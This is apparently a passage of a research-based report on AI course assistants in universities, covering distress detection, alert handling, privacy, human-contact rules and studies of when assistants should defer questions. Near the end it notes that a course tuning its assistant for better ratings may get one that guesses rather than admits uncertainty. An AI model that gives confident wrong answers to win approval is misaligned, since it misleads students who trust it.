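Suppose students send an assistant 1,000 messages, and two of them come from someone in danger. A detector flags 90% of the dangerous messages (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the harmless ones alone (its specificity). On average, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| No danger | 20.0 | 978.0 | 998 |
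| Total | 21.8 | 978.2 | 1,000 |

Only 1.8 of the 21.8 alarms are real, so **roughly 11 out of 12 are false**, even though the detector is right about 98% of all messages. This is because harmless messages are so much more common that 2% of them far outnumber 90% of the dangerous ones.

Raising the detector's specificity to 99.8% would cut false alarms to about two per 1,000 messages, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. Requiring a second detector to agree with the first would also help. If the second had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, about 80% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the pair would miss 19% of the dangerous messages instead of 10%. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, since "this assignment is killing me" could set off a false alarm in both.

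Some warning signs will produce more false alarms than others. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, lists signs of distress that products should detect, including mentions of suicide or self-harm, references to mental health conditions, phrases such as "no one will help," and spikes in use at night. A spike at night may indicate distress in a 12-year-old, but in a university course with a midnight deadline, that sign could flag much of the class.

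Whether 11 false alarms for each real one is too many depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that only displays a crisis line's number takes up a few seconds of the student's time, but one that sends security staff to their room could frighten them and might stop them from confiding in anyone again. The English standards call for tiered responses, from pointing the student to support pages to alerting the person in charge of safeguarding (students' safety and welfare). A person could also read the flagged conversation before anyone takes a drastic step. Here, that would mean reading about 22 messages instead of 1,000.

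A single course can't easily check whether its detector has 90% sensitivity. If two in every 1,000 messages are dangerous, someone would have to read about 50,000 messages to find 100 examples to test it on.

### Who reads an alert at 2 a.m.

An alert doesn't help much if the person who receives it is asleep. A wait like the Michigan course's 13.5 hours is annoying for a student stuck on a sorting function, but it could be disastrous for one who has written about suicide.

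Under the English standards, suppliers should collect the safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, confirm them before activation, and send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale." This ensures that an alert has a named recipient, but leaves the school and the supplier to agree on how to handle alerts that arrive outside school hours, such as on a Saturday night.

University instructors are usually a poor choice to receive these alerts, because they keep irregular hours, may have no training in crisis work and also grade the student. A counseling service or security desk with overnight staff would be better, but it would need enough people to handle the alerts. If 50 courses each received 1,000 messages a month, the detector in the example would send about 36 alerts a day, of which three would be real.

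The student needs help on the screen immediately, whoever receives the alert. Under the standards, a product's reply to distress should always direct the learner to human help, such as a teacher, family, friends or a crisis service. The government's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* explains the concern by citing "high profile cases" that pointed to a possible link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm. The reply also shouldn't promise that someone will be in touch unless someone is on duty, since a student who believes help is coming may not call anyone else.

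### The privacy a student gives up

To detect distress, software has to examine every student's messages, including the 998 harmless ones, and a false alarm lets a stranger read something the student thought was private. *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026) reports that 64.6% of students and 71.4% of faculty surveyed wanted conversations with an AI coach to remain completely private from instructors. It warns that students are unlikely to seek help if someone is monitoring them.

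The same paper recommends anonymous logs and ways to escalate to human counselors when necessary. These are compatible only if escalation means referring the student to a counselor, because software can show an anonymous student a counselor's phone number but can't identify the student to the counselor. A university therefore has to choose between complete anonymity and alerts that allow someone to find a student in danger.

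In interviews for *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), four of 25 instructors talked about using AI to learn what students didn't understand, and one described reading students' conversations with it to see "where people are getting tripped up." This helps instructors plan lectures, but a student who mentions a panic attack while asking about recursion may not expect the person who grades the exam to read it.

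The English standards offer a reasonable compromise. Teachers receive reports on how much personal and emotional content a learner shares, but not the content itself, and worrying patterns go to the safeguarding lead. Products should store the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, accessible only to authorized staff. A university could adopt the same arrangement and tell students about it before their first message.

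### What laws and official guidance require

The English standards come closest to requiring software to direct a distressed student to a person. But they set expectations for suppliers to schools and colleges, so they don't give university students a general right to have a person answer their questions.

Under the most relevant US federal rule, students in an online course can receive federal aid on the usual terms only if the course provides "regular and substantive interaction" with instructors. The Department of Education explained in the Federal Register (2020) that conversations with AI can count as academic engagement, but not as interaction with an instructor, because an instructor has to be a qualified person. Colleges that break the rule risk large fines, having to repay aid and, in egregious cases, losing eligibility for it, according to *Teaching in a Jetsons World* (2024), an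 article from WCET, a membership organization for digital learning.

The rule also covers students who ask for help. The University of Pittsburgh (2025) repeats the federal wording in its own regulation, which says an instructor must be responsible for "promptly and proactively" engaging with a student when monitoring shows a need, "or upon request by the student." The Department checks, among other things, responsiveness to requests for instructional support.

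The rule doesn't require an instructor to answer every question. A college can meet part of it by scheduling times when instructors are available, even if no students come. So an assistant could answer most questions on a forum, as long as instructors also hold those sessions, monitor students' progress and respond when students ask for an instructor. The rule defines substantive interaction as teaching, learning and assessment related to the course content, so it more clearly supports a student who wants an instructor to explain Project 2 than one who wants two more days to finish it.

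California's Senate Bill 928, which became law in August 2026, requires faculty members and instructors of record at California State University to be human. Laws from 2024 and 2025 already protect teaching positions at the state's community colleges, according to *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, from the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes. The bill still lets employees use AI tools for assistance, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 928* (2026). It guarantees that a course has a human instructor, but a question a student types into a chat window could still never reach that instructor.

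The federal requirement may change. The U.S. Department of Education's *Negotiated Rulemaking Higher Education 2026* (2026) lists a proposal, published on August 20, to revise related rules on accreditation and colleges' eligibility for aid. Third Way, a Washington think tank, warned in *Aiming for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation* that the Department might propose removing the distinction between online and correspondence courses. Required contact with instructors distinguishes the two, so removing the distinction would give colleges less reason to make sure a person is available when a student asks for one.

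## What deferral does to students' learning, trust and access to help

The cost rule compares the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from a deferral, and so far both numbers have been guesses. Experiments with students offer some evidence about each, but the evidence is much better for wrong answers than for waiting.

### Errors that students miss

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well people cope with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked on practice problems and could use the chatbot as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. A button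 under each reply let them report a problem, and they could earn a small bonus for doing so.

Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues add that undetected errors harmed learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. A student who follows bad advice and gets the problem wrong may conclude that they are bad at statistics.

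The 15% may understate how many people noticed an error, since some probably spotted one and didn't report it. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though such differences would not easily explain a gap of 30 percentage points or more. The drop applies only where the chatbot misled people. Suppose an assistant gives five wrong answers per 100 questions, and each lowers a student's chance of solving one related problem by 35 percentage points. Students would then solve about two fewer problems per 100 questions. The average loss is small, but it falls entirely on the few students who got the wrong answers.

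Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict.

Students can miss an AI's errors even when they know there are some to find. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students looked for three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1, now an old model. Eleven students found all three, and seven found none. One student first solved the problem on their own, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know what to do next. In ordinary use, students have less reason to look for errors. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), a study of an AI tutor for video lectures, users never pointed out its errors in their messages.

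Students can also become more confident as their answers get worse. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 students in a Canadian database course answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor often explained the question badly, which the researchers hadn't planned. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. No group revised without the tutor, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the question twice.

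One experiment seems to contradict this. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for 12 math problems. The feedback was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for a third. The fourth group got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than those who got none.

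These learners were more confused, and the researchers think they noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder as a result. If that explanation is right, the result is not very relevant to course assistants, because students can notice that a tutor is always wrong, but they have good reason to believe the one wrong answer from an assistant that is right 19 times out of 20. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is slightly closer to that situation, and its learning gain wasn't statistically significant.

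### What a student loses by waiting

*Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research as evidence that delayed feedback can reduce students' motivation, engagement and learning. That is plausible, but the research doesn't show how much harm an extra hour's wait does. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by randomly giving some students an answer at once and others the same answer the next morning.

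Two studies show what students lose when they get less help. In the study by Steinbach and colleagues, learners who received correct feedback learned significantly more than those who received nothing. In the UK mathematics trial, students who made a mistake got either a live chat or a pre-written hint. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that 94.9% of those who chatted with a human tutor resolved their misconception, compared with 86.8% of those who got the hint. Neither group waited for a first response, so the eight-point gap reflects the value of a conversation. Students whose questions are deferred might lose less, because an answer eventually comes, or more, because the assistant may offer no hint in the meantime.

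These figures give a very rough threshold for answering questions about the subject itself. If a wrong answer lowers a student's chance of success by 35 percentage points and a deferral lowers it by eight, the wrong answer is a little over four times as bad. Under the cost rule, the assistant should then answer only when it is at least about 77% likely to be right.

This estimate is too rough to set a threshold, because the two studies had different learners, subjects and measures. It also leaves out instructors' time, and counting that would lower the threshold further. But it suggests that a threshold of 97% is too cautious for a question about standard deviations. It doesn't apply to the student who was ill, because a wrong answer about the late policy could make them lose marks even if they understood everything in the course.

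Students may also learn something while they wait. A few of the Michigan students escalated a problem and then solved it themselves before the reply came. An instant answer would have saved them the effort, which is useful when a student is stuck on a file path but less so when the exercise is meant to make them work out the answer.

### Warnings lower trust, but don't show which answers are wrong

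If students could tell which answers to doubt, a course could let its assistant answer more questions. The simplest way to encourage doubt is to display a warning at all times.

Bo and colleagues tested the effect of ending an AI tutor's replies with a reminder to check them. The half of the students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks when they revised their answers, while the others lost 0.14. If the reminders had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words rather than 22, perhaps because they were explaining themselves more carefully.

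Warning students that an AI tutor may be wrong can lead them to ask for more hints without making them more accurate. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 pupils at a school in Tokyo who practiced algebra with a cartoon fox named Maddox. A pop-up told some pupils that Maddox could make mistakes and told the rest only to read his messages carefully. The warned pupils requested 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken.

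The pupils responded to a warning about Maddox by asking it for more help. They may have wanted to compare one hint with another, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. Maddox's hints were all correct, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch an error.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that made errors. When a version expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that the expressions of uncertainty have to be more credible, and that learners need something to keep them working when they stop using the chatbot. A version with shorter replies made logical fallacies easier to spot, but it didn't lead learners to consult other sources more often.

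A warning that appears on every answer lowers students' reliance on good and bad answers alike, unless it also gets them to check the answers. If 90 of an assistant's 100 answers are right and the warning leads students to ignore ten of the answers at random, they will ignore, on average, nine right answers and one wrong one.

Studies outside the classroom suggest that warnings change people's opinions of an AI system more easily than their use of it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people considered health information from a language model. Those who saw structured warnings about its risks trusted it less, 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13, but were about as confident in their decisions on whether to rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less, but their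 reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

Confidence percentages are more specific than a standing warning but have a related weakness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

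The percentage is useful only if it changes what happens next. It could prompt a student to check an answer about recursion against the textbook. The student who was ill would find a message like this more useful: "The syllabus doesn't cover illness, so I've sent your question to the instructor."

### Whether visible deferral makes students trust the rest too much

If an assistant regularly tells students that it doesn't know, they might reasonably infer that it answers only when it is sure, and stop checking the answers it gives. Deferral would then prevent some errors but make the remaining ones more harmful.

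*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make this inference. In the study, 599 participants judged an AI system's responses over 18 interactions. Some of the answers were right and some wrong. Depending on the group, the system never refused to answer, refused occasionally or refused often, with or without an explanation. Participants didn't rate answers from the systems that refused as more accurate than answers from the one that never did.

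This is good evidence against the objection, but it comes from a single sitting and general questions about subjects such as health and law. The researchers also scripted the refusals, so participants probably had little chance to learn that a refusal meant the system would have been wrong. Students who use an assistant for a whole semester might learn that. The experiment measured how accurate the answers seemed, and a student could give an answer the same rating but check it less often.

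Some extra trust would also be justified. In the earlier example with 100 questions, a 90% threshold raises the accuracy of the posted answers from about 85% to 95%. Students who noticed the difference could sensibly check answers a little less, and would be overtrusting the assistant only if they assumed that every posted answer was correct.

Trust can rise without any deferral. In the programming course at KAIST in South Korea, where the assistant had no rule for deferring, students' average trust in it rose from 3.27 out of 5 before they used it to 3.51 at the end, according to Kweon and colleagues. Trust may also depend on who provides the assistant. One student in the Canadian course told Bo and colleagues that without the professor's guarantee, "I would not trust its output." At EPFL, too, students' trust seemed to depend heavily on the instructor's review.

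In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students gave a tutor lower ratings after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away, whether they thought the tutor was human or AI. One student said of an AI tutor's error, "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess."

In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate than the right ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Students may therefore give an assistant low ratings even when it is right not to answer, as with the illness question, and a course that tunes its assistant to get better ratings may end up with one that guesses.

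### Questions that the class no longer sees

A question on a forum can help students who didn't ask it, and anyone who reads a wrong answer can correct it, as people sometimes did on Kwame's forum. In a private chat, classmates never see the question, and instructors may not notice when thirty students misunderstand the same slide.

*The Medium is the Message* (Mittal, Tang and colleagues) compared public and private questions in two Berkeley computing courses with about 1,500 students in total. During live lectures, students could post questions where the class could see them, and teaching assistants would answer. While watching recordings, students could privately ask Askademia, an AI tool that searches the lectures and course notes.

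| | Public questions to teaching assistants | Private questions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions analyzed | 992 | 4,511 |
| Average per lecture, computer science | 23.5 | 93.1 |
| Average per lecture, data science | 16.6 | 71.8 |
| Average questions per conversation | 1.06 | 1.93 |
| Students who asked at least five | 31 | 121 |

Students were much more likely to ask the AI what something meant. Such questions made up 40.2% of the private ones in computer science and 36.8% in data science, compared with about 25% of the public ones in each course. In absolute numbers, that is roughly 1,750 private questions about definitions and 250 public ones. (A language model sorted the questions, and it agreed with a human labeler on the type 81% of the time, so these counts are approximate.)

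Questions asked in public show instructors what to explain again, but many of the students who asked the private tool these 1,750 questions probably wouldn't have asked them in public. The tool let students pause the recording and ask several questions about one moment, and about half of the questions came in such clusters. Moving them to a public channel could therefore leave instructors with fewer questions to learn from.

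The study can't show how much of the difference came from privacy. Students also knew that an AI would answer, had more time to ask, and may have been revising for an exam instead of hearing the material for the first time. The public channel was a live lecture queue, which is more hurried than an ordinary forum. Because both channels were available, the figures don't show that private questions replaced public ones.

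At KAIST, Kweon and colleagues counted 144 questions to human staff on the previous year's question platform and 3,869 to the AI in the year they introduced it. Questions about machine learning theory rose from 8.3% of the total (about 12) to 35% (about 1,350). Students probably had more than 12 questions about theory the year before, but kept most of them to themselves or asked somewhere else.

A drop in questions to staff is hard to interpret. According to the title of a report on Berkeley's 61A Bot, a programming assistant, AI assistants "save students homework time and reduce demands on staff." Both are benefits. But if forum posts fall because students have moved to a private assistant, instructors will have less work but also know less about what the class finds hard.

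Giving the AI classmates' posts doesn't seem to be enough to make up for the missing classmates. For *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, two graduate students in education rated simulated AI replies to 300 academic questions from university forums. When the AI was given similar posts from other students, its replies scored lower on teaching skills such as clearing up misunderstandings. The researchers used Llama 3, an old model, so a current one might make better use of the posts.

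A more promising option is to keep the chats private but share useful answers with the class. Software could group the week's questions, remove personal details, and send instructors the ten most common, along with the assistant's answers. Instructors could then correct the answers and post them on the forum. The list should cover course material, such as a lecture slide that drew twenty questions, and leave out personal matters such as illness.

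### What the largest studies found about human support

The largest experiment on AI in university courses is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, from November 2026. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would get the tools right away and which would get them a term later. They compared how results changed from earlier terms.

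The researchers measured learning with supervised, in-person exams that students took without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. They found no significant change in engagement or satisfaction with the course.

The trial shows that AI tools can improve learning when instructors design them. The tools ranged from syllabus guides to simulated business clients, and the trial did not randomly assign classes to different rules for involving a person. It therefore can't show whether the tools deferred too often or too rarely, or whether students would have learned more under a different rule.

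One instructor deferred all of the class's questions by never releasing the AI tool. Its answers weren't accurate enough, and there was no time to improve them.

In the classes that got AI tools, 2,019 students answered a survey. Of the 1,157 who commented on what they disliked or wanted improved, about 35 (3.0%) asked for continued human support, and roughly 120 suggested making the AI more accurate. These numbers don't show that few students value instructors, because the survey asked about the AI tools and students still had their usual instructors. One student was glad not to have to attend office hours "for every single minuscule question," but that doesn't mean the student no longer wanted office hours.

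Six of the 25 instructors interviewed had noticed changes in how students used human support. One said that fewer students sent emails about logistics or came to office hours. Instructors might welcome fewer emails, but fewer visits are more worrying because students also come to office hours with problems they can't explain in a chat.

KAIST's deployment is the other large source of evidence. It ran for 14 weeks in autumn 2024, and 235 of the 472 students who agreed to take part used the assistant at least once. Kweon and colleagues surveyed students before, during and after the deployment, and asked them to rate human instructors on the same scales:

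| Average rating out of 5 | AI assistant, before use | AI assistant, after use | Human instructors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.64 | 3.54 | 3.96 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.27 | 3.51 | 4.38 |
| Appropriate style | 3.71 | 3.92 | 4.07 |

The biggest gap was in trust. Students still tended to feel more comfortable asking the AI, and those who used it most became more comfortable over time. Perhaps they wanted an instructor's answer but felt less comfortable asking for it.

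This deployment didn't test a deferral policy either. It had no comparison group, and the assistant was instructed to answer any course-related question. It was allowed to answer without the retrieved course material and had no rule for passing a question to a person. Ten of the 128 students who used it at least five times reported invented or incorrect answers. Because learners rarely notice planted errors, that count is a poor measure of how many wrong answers the assistant gave.

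A smaller survey also suggests that students want both kinds of help. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, students at Trinity College Dublin rated the AI's answers 4.19 out of 5 for being helpful and informative. They averaged 2.78 when asked how often they would prefer it to a real tutor, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always").

### Which students lose most

Beginners are most at risk from wrong answers. Stevens News reports that in the statistics experiment, practice scores fell further among people who knew less about the subject. In the math experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback.

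Beginners also ask more questions. At KAIST, students with no coding experience averaged 62.2 exchanges with the assistant, while advanced programmers averaged 4.5. If 5% of its answers were wrong, a beginner with the average number of exchanges would have received about three wrong answers, and most of the advanced programmers would have received none. This overstates the difference for many beginners, because a few heavy users can raise an average. Six students accounted for 1,154 of the 3,869 exchanges.

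The statistics experiment also found that non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, and that women's practice scores fell further than men's when the chatbot made errors. The published summary doesn't explain why. One experiment with 177 people is a weak basis for a general claim about women, but it is reason enough for a course to check whether errors affect some groups more than others, provided the course doesn't respond by giving those groups less access to the assistant.

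Personality may also affect how students respond to deferral. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, or how strongly they prefer a definite answer to uncertainty. Those with a high need for it gave lower ratings to systems that refused to answer. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so deferral may be especially protective for some of the students who complain about it most.

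A deferral that makes the student find a person harms a different group, students who are reluctant to ask one. In the KAIST survey, 58% of students had at some point held back a question from a human instructor because they felt uncomfortable, didn't want to be a burden or feared that it would sound silly. These students averaged 13.2 exchanges with the assistant, compared with 7.8 for the others. If the assistant had told them to email a human teaching assistant, they would have faced the same worries that had kept them from asking before.

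A first-year student who is new to programming and unsure of their English may not notice a wrong answer, and may not email anyone after a referral. Raising the threshold for answering gives that student fewer wrong answers but more referrals.

Forwarding avoids much of this conflict, because the software sends the question to the instructor and the student only has to agree. The software could also write the question in clear English and show it to the student before sending it. The student would still have to wait for an answer, but wouldn't need the confidence to start the conversation.

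A course could also have its assistant defer more often when a topic is new. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics experiment, suggests that chatbots may be unsuitable when students first meet a concept and more useful later, when they know the basics and are preparing for a test. But banning the assistant from every new topic would remove it when beginners have the most questions. A higher threshold for answering in the first week of a topic would be a milder version of her advice, if instructors had time for the extra questions.
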